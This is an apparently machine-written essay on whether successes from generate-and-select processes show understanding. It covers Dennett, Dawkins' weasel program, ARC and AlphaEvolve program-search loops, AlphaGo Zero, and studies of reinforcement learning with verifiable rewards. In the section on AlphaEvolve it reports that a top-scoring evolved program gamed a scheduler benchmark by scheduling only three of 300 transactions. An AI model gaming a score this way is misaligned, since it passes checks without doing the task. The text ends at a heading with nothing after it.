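The Darwinian creature has a good reason to avoid the berry, and it does avoid it, but without having that reason in mind. Dennett called this competence without comprehension and thought it was the normal condition of living things. He liked to quote Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was exactly right, and he paired it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic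 is.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, describes comprehension as "almost always optional" and, where it exists, as partial and variable, even in people. He recommends assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension until there is evidence otherwise.

One of Dennett's examples is a rat that gets sick after eating something with a new taste. After that single experience it avoids the taste, as if it had worked out what poisoned it. But if experimenters give a rat a harmless sweet drink and then make it ill with an injection, the rat will refuse the drink too. A person who understood poisoning would go back to the drink on learning about the injection. The rat has what Dennett calls a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model, which works until the conditions change. Changing the conditions is the same test as asking someone who solved the light blue patch puzzle what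 the answer would be if the patch were elsewhere.

Dennett thought comprehension grew gradually out of competences, and was neither an illusion nor something altogether different from competence. Children use words before they understand what words are, and the understanding develops through the use. On this view, a language model could partially understand some things, but its success is not grounds for inferring that it does.

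### Is the tower really made of generate-and-test?

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argues that Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test omits classical conditioning, which is not a form of generate-and-test. In this kind of learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. The dogs learned this correlation without trying out various responses to the bell and keeping the one that was rewarded. An animal could learn this way even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad ones.

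Classical conditioning is also very widespread. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it, and it has been reported in a sea anemone in one old experiment. Trial-and-error learning is patchier and seems to occur only in animals that are also capable of conditioning. Godfrey-Smith concludes, with some caution about missing evidence, that the first way of adapting within a lifetime that natural selection produced probably did not itself work by selection.

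He thinks the abilities above the Skinnerian floor don't stack like a tower. Bees can learn abstract relations such as "larger than", and some animals make mental maps. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate, though neither has much of a social life, so learning from others can't be reserved for the top floor. These abilities seem to have evolved separately and in no fixed order, and they form a network with branches that can rejoin.

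He also accuses Dennett of making it too easy to be Popperian. Dennett sometimes counts any animal that uses information to filter its actions before trying them, a test that fish and classical conditioning would pass. Godfrey-Smith argues that a real inner trial has to assess the consequences of an action the animal has not performed, and that this may take a grasp of cause and effect. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it has only learned the association, it can wait for the next windy day, but if it grasps the cause, it can shake the branch itself. In an experiment with this structure, two-year-old children produced the effect themselves. New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, did not, though they could learn by repeating whatever had brought them food.

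Dennett's *Comment to Clatterbuck*, published the same year, answers a different critic, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, but parts of it bear on these points. Dennett describes his four creatures as deliberate caricatures and admits that he had said too little about how one kind could evolve into the next. He suggests that the earliest Popperian creatures ranked their options by an immediate good or bad feeling. That suggestion largely answers the complaint about branches, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the low bar, because a creature can recoil from an option without working out what it would lead to.

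It also does not answer the point about conditioning. Dennett held that a generate-and-test process must be at the bottom of every adaptive improvement. This could mean that natural selection built the capacity for conditioning, in which case Godfrey-Smith agrees and grants selection a kind of overall primacy. It could also mean that the dog learns about the bell by generating and testing, but the evidence is against that. Campbell's regress had the same ambiguity, and the modest reading is again the defensible one.

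### The weasel program

To produce eyes and brains, selection has to build on what it kept. Merely picking the best of a batch of random candidates could hardly have produced them. Richard Dawkins, a British evolutionary biologist, demonstrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a short program whose target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL.

The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 26 letters or a space. That makes 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰, so specifying the right one takes 133 bits. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need a million million million million million years to find it by typing fresh random strings.

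The program instead started with a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and copied that one in turn. By the thirtieth generation it had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, with 24 characters right. It reached the target in generation 43, after about half an hour.

Suppose there were 100 copies in each of 43 generations, or 4,300 strings in all. The best of 4,300 random strings would typically have about six characters right. Choosing once among 4,300 candidates adds at most 12 bits of information. Choosing among 100 adds at most 6.6 bits, but 43 such choices could add up to 286. The limit of log₂ N bits for N candidates applies to each round separately, so keeping partial successes lets a small number of candidates achieve what they could not in a single round.

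Partial successes help only if the test detects them. Cziko's counterexample is a thief with a stolen bank card, who has 10,000 possible PINs to try and learns nothing from a wrong one except not to try it again. If the cash machine displayed the number of correct digits, the thief could find the PIN in at most 37 tries by changing one digit at a time.

The standard objection to the weasel program is that Dawkins supplied the target. The program didn't discover a line of Shakespeare, because all 133 bits of it were in the computer from the start, and the comparison with the target passed them to the string a few at a time. A success of this kind is evidence about whoever wrote the target, not about the copying process.

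Dawkins himself wrote that the model is misleading because evolution has no long-term goal, and that in nature the criterion is always short-term survival or reproduction. He offered it only to show how much faster cumulative selection is than single-step selection, and for that purpose it doesn't matter where the target came from. In a later book he described programs that evolved spider webs and scored each web on how many flies it caught, so nobody had to specify the best web in advance.

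The program also makes the search easier by rewarding partial progress. A string with 24 correct characters scores better than one with 23, even though both are nonsense. Nothing guarantees such a reward in nature, where half an adaptation has to be already useful or at least harmless. Anyone who sets up a cumulative search therefore contributes a good deal by finding a score that rises on the way to the solution. Greenblatt's pass-or-fail filter did not reward partial progress, and his revision step had to provide that guidance.

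### Does selection create or only filter?

Biologists were arguing about how much credit selection deserves long before language models existed. Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist who thought that new species arise through sudden large mutations, compared natural selection to a sieve. He ended a 1905 book by remarking that selection may explain the survival of the fittest but cannot explain their arrival.

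Elliott Sober gave the modern version of this view in 1984. His example was a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why a particular child, Sam, can. That explanation concerns Sam's teachers and parents, and it would be the same without the rule. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a population consists of animals with good eyes, but not why any particular animal has them.

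The philosopher Karen Neander objected in 1988 that this leaves out what selection does over many generations. Suppose that in a population of a million, an adaptation needs mutation A and then mutation B, and each occurs once in a million births. If A brings no advantage and only one animal carries it, the chance that its single offspring also acquires B is one in a million. If A is useful and has spread to the whole population, the chance that at least one animal in the next generation has both is 63%. Although selection caused neither mutation, it helps to explain why an animal with both ever existed, which is the kind of arrival de Vries had said it couldn't explain.

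Sober defended his position in 1995, but the two claims are more compatible than the exchange suggests, because Neander explains how a combination of traits came to exist, while Sober asks why this particular rabbit has it. Their remaining disagreement depends partly on a puzzle about identity. If earlier selection had gone differently, a different rabbit would probably have been born, rather than this one with worse eyes.

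Both arguments carry over to Greenblatt's programs. Sober's classroom example exactly matches the first stage, before any revision. The filter explains why the surviving programs all fit the examples, but each program fits because of what GPT-4o wrote in it. We should therefore credit the generator with the solution and the search with finding it among the failures.

Neander's argument is plausible for the revision step. GPT-4o would not have written the repairs if Greenblatt had not selected the near misses, so selection partly explains why the repairs exist. Selection isn't the full explanation, because a mutation does not depend on what was wrong with the parent, whereas GPT-4o was shown its error and may have worked out what to change.

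In a two-part history of this dispute (2016 and 2019), the historian and philosopher of biology John Beatty argues that calling selection creative means saying that it initiates evolutionary change and is responsible for the presence of the variation it acts on. Darwin's followers could say this because they thought variation was plentiful, slight and without a useful direction of its own, so any direction had to come from selection. The mutationists thought variation arose in large steps, more or less finished, which left selection little to do except reject failures.

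Whether selection creates therefore depends partly on the generator and can differ between systems. The more finished the candidates are when they reach the selector, the less of the result can be credited to the search. The weasel program is as Darwinian as possible, since its errors are tiny and undirected and the selector supplies all the direction. A language model that writes a complete proof in one go is much closer to what de Vries had in mind.

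Darwin was inclined to credit the selector. In 1868 he imagined an architect who builds a fine house from uncut stones found at the foot of a cliff, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches and long ones for the lintels. He wrote that we would admire the architect even though the stones got their shapes by accident. Unlike natural selection, though, the architect knows what an arch is and has a plan of the house. The comparison therefore justifies crediting natural selection with the result, but not with an understanding of building.

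### Knowledge without anyone who understands

The human eye shows that selection can produce knowledge, in Campbell's original sense, without understanding. The eye's shape fits the laws of optics so well that an engineer could learn about light from it. Most of its focusing happens at the cornea, where light passes from air into the eye. Under water everything looks blurry, because water and cornea have nearly the same optical density and the cornea hardly bends light. Someone who understands lenses can predict this without going under water, and can also see that a pocket of air in front of the eye would fix it. Selection on land shaped our eyes without any such prediction. Fish see clearly under water because their ancestors went through a different history of selection, in which a great many fish died.

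A process can accumulate knowledge without understanding it, and its product may not understand it either. Natural selection produced the eye, but neither can explain why the eye works, predict how well it would see underwater, or design a diving mask.

Inferring that products of selection can't understand would be just as wrong, because natural selection also produced the brains of the people who worked out optics. If Campbell's thesis is true in its strongest form, Newton's theory of colours also came from blind variation and selective retention. Every success would then have a history of selection, whether or not it involved understanding, so that history couldn't count as evidence for or against understanding.

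## Repeated rounds and training on selected results

The results of a search can go into a prompt or into the model itself. Greenblatt put GPT-4o's near misses into new prompts, which did not change the model. Developers can also train a model on selected results, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The model then retains what the search found, and testing it without the search shows how well it does alone.

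### Revising programs

*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an ARC entry from late 2024 that extended Greenblatt's single revision step to several generations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote a first batch of Python programs. A computer ranked them by how many example grids they reproduced exactly, then by how many individual cells they got right. Sonnet received the best programs in new prompts and wrote revised versions. This cycle repeated, producing up to 500 programs per puzzle. The entry scored 53.6% on the public leaderboard, compared with 43% for Greenblatt's method.

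Counting cells rewards partial progress, as the weasel program's score did, but keeping only the highest scorers can discard a useful idea. If thirty programs solve the first two examples and one program solves only the third, the top ten will all lack what that program got right. Some of the prompts therefore combined several programs that together covered every example.

A test on 60 training puzzles compared four generations of 50 programs with a single batch of 200. The four generations solved 45 puzzles, 26 in the first generation and 19 through revisions, while the single batch solved 42. If the first 50 programs in the single batch also solved about 26, the other 150 solved about 16, so revising solved about three more puzzles than starting afresh. A gap that small could easily be luck, and prompts that contain earlier programs take more compute to run.

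### AlphaEvolve and plain sampling

AlphaEvolve runs this kind of loop on problems with a numerical score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, describes a system that maintains a population of programs. A language model varies the programs, and fixed code runs each one and scores the result. In one problem, a program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii.

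Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much evolution improves results. They gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Picking the best of many independently generated programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine. A simple sequential method that included earlier programs in later prompts did so on six. It chose those programs at random from the ones that had run successfully, regardless of their scores.

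AlphaEvolve itself was far ahead on one problem, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, and neither simple method found more than 438. But ShinkaEvolve found only 402, so evolution alone doesn't explain the lead. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and it had more expert advice.

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482.

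These comparisons also depend on how one counts attempts. An evolutionary system's prompts contain earlier programs and get longer during the run. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one evolved program used about as many tokens as six independent ones. They then compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using equal token budgets. Evolution was at most 5% ahead in 11 of the 15 comparisons, slightly behind in one, and 23% to 28% ahead in the other three. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end while evolution was still gaining, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution more.

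All three large leads were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. Independent sampling also did worst on a Heilbronn problem in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good arrangement keeps improving it on this problem, whereas on the other tasks writing a new program works almost as well. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a larger benefit from elaborate evolution. On the 26-circle problem, a basic loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system, though the two may use different numbers of tokens per evaluation.

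Repeated selection also amplifies any flaw in the selector. One task in Oved and colleagues' study was to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The top-scoring program reached five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick.

If revising earlier programs does little better than sampling new ones, a loop's success is about as informative as any other pass@k result. A large benefit from revising is harder to interpret. The model may have worked out what was wrong with the earlier program, or a helpful score may have guided the search, as it did in the weasel program, which improved quickly without understanding anything. Replacing the model's revisions with random edits to the same programs would help distinguish these explanations. If random edits did nearly as well, most of the improvement would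 be due to the score.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, gives clearer evidence because its makers tested it with its search procedure switched off. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combined this search with a neural network. For any position, the network gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. The search used these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, running 1,600 simulations per move during training. It then produced its own move probabilities, which usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's.

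AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights and never trained on human games. The program played against itself, using a search to choose every move. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's and its forecasts of game results came closer to the actual results. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate. The final version played 29 million games in 40 days.

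With search, the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network looked no moves ahead and played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with its own search. By these ratings, the network without search would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

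Silver and colleagues give a rating for the network without the search only after training. Before training, its weights were random and it played at random, so its skill must have risen enormously. The network had no human games to learn from, and although its design may have suited Go, that design was the same before training. Training repeatedly adjusted the weights to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The skill that remained without the search must therefore have come from earlier searches, which is what Campbell meant by a substitute that stores past selections.

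The network also cannot have memorised its games move by move. At roughly 200 moves a game, 29 million games contain about six billion positions, while Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A new game soon reaches a position the network has never seen, so it must have stored something that applies to new positions.

Using knowledge in new cases is one sign of understanding, but a strong player can still lack a simple idea. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, a later program that also learned from self-play and was stronger than any person. They lured it into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. A strong amateur learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo played well in a wide range of ordinary positions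 but failed in an unusual one that people could easily work out.

### Does training on correct answers add ability?

Language-model developers use a related method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the incorrect ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model reasoning ability it didn't already have.

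*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

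Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one.

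Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model likelier to give answers it could already give. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes, since one base model gave at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a matching difference inside the networks, where learning from a stronger model's solutions brought many new components into use and reinforcement learning brought in few.

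On this reading, training moves information from the selector to the generator. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs about 6.6 bits from the selector, and one that solves it 90% of the time needs almost none. The trained model is more useful, but its higher first-attempt rate is little reason to think it understands more, because whatever understanding produced the occasional correct answer was there before training.

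Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to isolate what training had changed in a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. That third can hardly reflect new mathematical understanding, since the word contains no mathematics.

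The later substitutions are harder to dismiss, because a model may need help at only a few points and still fail without it. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices there mattered. The mixture also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

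### How training loses rare solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) examined which problems a model can no longer solve after training. The table gives the percentage of olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH that Qwen2.5-7B solved. The figures for the trained model are averages of three runs.

| Attempts | Base model | After ordinary training | After training with protection |
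|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 36.8 | 42.9 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 |
| 64 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 67.9 |
| 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 |

After ordinary training, the model solved slightly more problems in one attempt than the base model did in four. Its advantage shrank as both models made more attempts, and at 256 attempts each it did slightly worse than the base model. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou found that the losses were concentrated among those the base model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving within 256. On these, ordinary training cut pass@256 by 39 percentage points.

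Zhou's explanation is that correct answers to these problems rarely appeared in training. Training compared answers in groups of eight. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of such groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Training on other problems also changes the same weights and can make the model's usual wrong answer more dominant. A rare correct approach may therefore disappear before it is ever rewarded, just as a useful mutation can die out before it spreads. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because every game of self-play has a winner, however badly both sides play.

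The loss is avoidable. On problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts, Zhou replaced the usual training with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The resulting model, shown in the last column of the table, scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts. On an easier benchmark, even ordinary training slightly raised pass@256. Zhou tested only one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

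A small change in pass@256 can also hide larger gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after standard training, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Part of this turnover may be luck, since a model that solves a problem on average once in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it in any set of 256. Losing such a rare success also does not show that the model has lost understanding.

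### Evidence of new abilities

Other studies have found gains that are harder to explain as making existing answers more likely. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it used strategies the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial symbol-rewriting task with fully known pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before training, even when it was given many more attempts then. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions but withheld their combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

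A model can appear to gain a new ability just by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the success rate for the whole problem rises to 16.8%.

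Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. A base model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. With several thousand attempts it would almost certainly succeed, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the ability was already there. But if the problem had 20 steps, a model with a 30% chance on each step would solve it about once in 29 billion attempts, while a model with a 90% chance on each would solve it 12% of the time. No practical amount of sampling would make up that difference. Even so, a person who becomes more accurate at adding digits can finish longer sums without understanding addition any better.

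The evidence that training teaches models to combine skills is mixed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems only if its earlier training had included some chains. A model that had the separate skills but had not been trained on any chains did not improve.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Qu taught small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to its first digit. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, performed each operation perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning didn't help. After 100 worked examples of mixed problems, the model's pass@1 was 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning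 had done more than make the first attempt more reliable.

Another model, Gemma-3-1B, seemed to be an exception because it also failed every mixed test problem, yet improved under reinforcement learning without worked examples. But according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so training could select those rare successes and build on them. Qu's tasks are very simple, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning can turn a few accidental successes into a dependable skill, and that it has no effect when there are none.

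### Why a better first attempt may reflect memorised patterns

A checker that tests only the final answer rewards any method that gets it right, including memorised templates and faulty reasoning. On familiar problems, a template may work almost as often as understanding does, so a correct first attempt does little to show which one the model used. If the problem changes so that the template no longer fits, a model following it might succeed 5% of the time and one that understands the problem 80%. A success would then favour understanding by 16 to 1.

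Several experiments have changed the problems in this way. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on the separate mathematical skills they had trained on, but reinforcement learning left accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and still use a brittle substitute in other domains. A model that reasons soundly on familiar problems may therefore not reason the same way elsewhere.

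Other results are harder to explain by memorised templates. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, using new arrangements of operations. They remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). These results seem to reflect a partial grasp of how to build expressions.

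## Creativity research and whether people also generate and select

A person playing Countdown usually tries several combinations before finding one that hits the target, and nobody takes the failed attempts as a sign that the player doesn't understand arithmetic. Greenblatt defended his ARC method in much the same way. People who understand things also generate and select, which suggests that generating and selecting can't rule out understanding.

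The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest. People who understand arithmetic also make slips, but slips aren't a sign of understanding. How much a success shows depends on how many candidates there were and how likely each was to be right, so a comparison with people needs some idea of both. Psychologists who study creativity have mostly argued about how good people's ideas are before any testing, while chess researchers have also counted how many ideas people consider.

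### Simonton's measures

Dean Keith Simonton of the University of California, Davis, is the main defender among psychologists of Campbell's blind-variation thesis. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. All three reflect the thinker's point of view, so the same idea can be creative for one person and routine for another.

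- The initial probability, p, measures how readily the idea comes to mind. It is 1 for an idea that comes at once and 0 for one that comes only after a break from the problem.
- The usefulness, u, can be the share of the requirements that the idea turns out to meet.
- The prior knowledge, v, measures how well the thinker already knew how useful the idea would be. It is 0 for ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge.

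He then defines

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

Because creativity is the product of originality, usefulness and non-obviousness, an idea that completely fails one of these conditions scores zero. Simonton gives three examples in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*: a reinvented wheel isn't original, a bank safe made of soap bubbles is useless, and a straightforward adaptation of someone else's patent is obvious.

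Suppose an idea is unlikely to occur to someone (p = 0.1), turns out to work well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and its sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. The table keeps p and u the same and changes only v, how much the thinker knew beforehand.

| Prior knowledge (v) | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
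| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The idea works equally well in every row, but it is less creative the more the thinker already knew that it would work. Simonton accepts this consequence. He counts solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula as expertise with no creativity, because the mathematician knows that the answer will be right.

### Does creativity exclude understanding?

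The variable v measures knowledge that an idea will work, while understanding is a grasp of why it works. So even if creative ideas require not knowing whether they will work, a creative success isn't necessarily evidence against understanding. A student who copies an answer from the back of a textbook has a v close to 1 and may understand nothing. An engineer can understand bridges very well and still not know whether a new design will stand until someone tests a model.

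The measures also describe only the moment when the idea occurs. According to Simonton, testing a creative idea turns it into expertise. If an idea starts with p and v at 0 and proves fully useful, both will be 1 the next time the thinker needs it. Someone can therefore come up with an idea blindly and understand it soon afterward, once they have tested it.

This makes the score depend on when the idea is taken to have occurred. Simonton calls Einstein's special theory of relativity highly creative because it was original, useful and surprising. Einstein derived it from two principles, and he presumably had strong reasons to trust it by the time he finished. If the idea occurred at the start of that reasoning, v was low, but if it occurred at the end, v was high and the theory's creativity score falls towards zero. The measure seems incomplete, since good reasoning can lower the score.

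Still, v is useful for separating expertise from a lucky guess. In both cases, the idea comes to mind at once and works, so p and u are close to 1. Simonton gives the example of finding that a common catalyst works for a new reaction without sound knowledge of why it should. Such a success may be a fluke that holds only in unusual conditions. An observer who sees only a correct first attempt can't tell whether it came from expertise or luck.

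Knowledge can get in the way of good ideas. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave chess players positions with two solutions, a familiar one and a better, less familiar one. Even experts who saw the familiar solution tended to miss the better one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But this happened less to stronger players, so there is no simple trade-off between knowing a subject and having new ideas about it.

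### Objections to blind variation

Simonton calls an idea blind if the thinker doesn't know in advance how useful it will be, and he builds the same ignorance into his definition of creativity. Creative ideas are therefore blind by definition, so his formulas can't show that human thought is blind. Simonton admits that the theory can look like a tautology, and that anyone can avoid its conclusion by rejecting his definition of creativity. His critics want to know how well people direct their thinking toward useful ideas.

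The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that creative people direct their thinking, and once called the blind-variation theory of creativity a "conventional religious faith". Simonton replies that blind variation takes exceptional determination, because the thinker has to persist through many failures. But persistence doesn't explain how people choose what to try, which was also part of Sternberg's objection. The psychologist Robert Weisberg traces creative work to ordinary thinking and deep knowledge of a field. The computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta argued from case histories that creators' goals and knowledge shape their ideas before any selection. Sanches de Oliveira (2022), in *From Something Old to Something New*, reports a similar objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who holds that creativity combines existing mental representations and that discoveries are never entirely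 blind. Galileo, for example, pointed his telescope at Jupiter on purpose, though he may not have meant to discover its moons.

Simonton found that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* did not improve steadily, and he took this as a sign of blind variation. In *Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian* (2007), the psychologist Liane Gabora replied that no result of the study could have supported the theory, which she called "not only unlikely" but "impossible". She thinks natural selection can't describe how people conceive ideas, because a thinker keeps transforming an idea instead of choosing among separate, finished variants.

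Her complaint about the sketches seems right. An artist with a clear plan might work on one figure at a time and make the whole picture look worse before it looked better. Uneven progress is likely with or without blind variation, so it is weak evidence for either. Her word "impossible" is harder to defend, because her argument is about Darwin's theory, and Campbell's theory did not depend on Darwin's.

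Simonton has since conceded that calling the theory Darwinian was a mistake. Campbell's 1960 article did not cite Darwin. Simonton also no longer equates "blind" with "random".

In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2010), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner had already explained that the two sides were using "blind" in different senses, neither of which means random. Biologists call a variation blind if its merit did nothing to make it more likely. Campbell later preferred the word "unjustified", meaning that the thinker doesn't know in advance whether the idea is any good. Suppose a doctor thinks of three likely diagnoses without knowing which is right. The ideas aren't blind in the biologists' sense, because the symptoms guided the doctor to all three, but they are blind in Campbell's sense, because the doctor isn't certain. Kronfeldner describes the debate as "much ado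 about almost nothing" because both sides can agree about everything the thinker did in a case like this.

It is better to ask how much guidance people have than whether to call them blind. Dietrich and Haider (2017), in *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought*, describe a broad consensus that human ideas are partly sighted, and suggest that this sight comes from the brain's predictions. A thinker imagines what a solution would achieve and searches for ideas that fit. Unlike biological evolution, thought can also pass through stages that would never work in practice, much as builders use scaffolding to hold up an unfinished arch.

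Valtulina and de Rooij (2019), in *The Predictive Creative Mind*, asked 57 students to invent advertising ideas for a "smart backpack" and to give their reasons for each step. The students reported predictions and evaluations throughout, including when deciding whether to develop a concept further or look for another. They may have made up some of these reasons because the researchers asked for them. If the reports are roughly accurate, though, people start selecting well before they have a finished idea, so counting finished ideas misses much of the process.

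### The equal-odds rule

Simonton also looked for evidence in whole careers. Under his equal-odds rule, the share of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many they produce, so the way to have more successes is to make more attempts. If one paper in ten is a hit, a scientist who writes 20 papers should have about two hits, and one who writes 200 should have about 20.

Some of the data fit the idea that people also generate and select. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of that scientist's papers, which suggests that luck largely determines which paper does best. But they also found that each scientist has a stable personal factor that raises or lowers the impact of everything they write.

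Simonton also lists several studies that challenged the rule, including one of two American songwriters. He accepts a 2021 result from Boris Forthmann and colleagues that people who produce more tend to have more hits, but that this doesn't mean their share of hits stays constant. A single career can be hard to interpret. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* reports that Simonton scored Shakespeare's 37 plays for popularity and found that their quality varied a great deal, with the most popular written at around age 38. A peak like that counts against the strict rule only if Shakespeare wasn't also writing more plays in those years.

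Even a perfectly constant success rate throughout a career wouldn't show that people generate ideas blindly. A composer's rate could stay constant at one work in a hundred or at nine in ten, and a composer who succeeds nine times in ten evidently knows something about what will work.

Simonton now says that the equal-odds rule does not test his theory. Campbell wrote about single thoughts, whereas a finished work contains many ideas that have already survived the creator's own selection. The public then judges the work by standards the creator may not share. A steady share of hits could therefore come from steady self-criticism as easily as from blind generation.

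### Edison's filament

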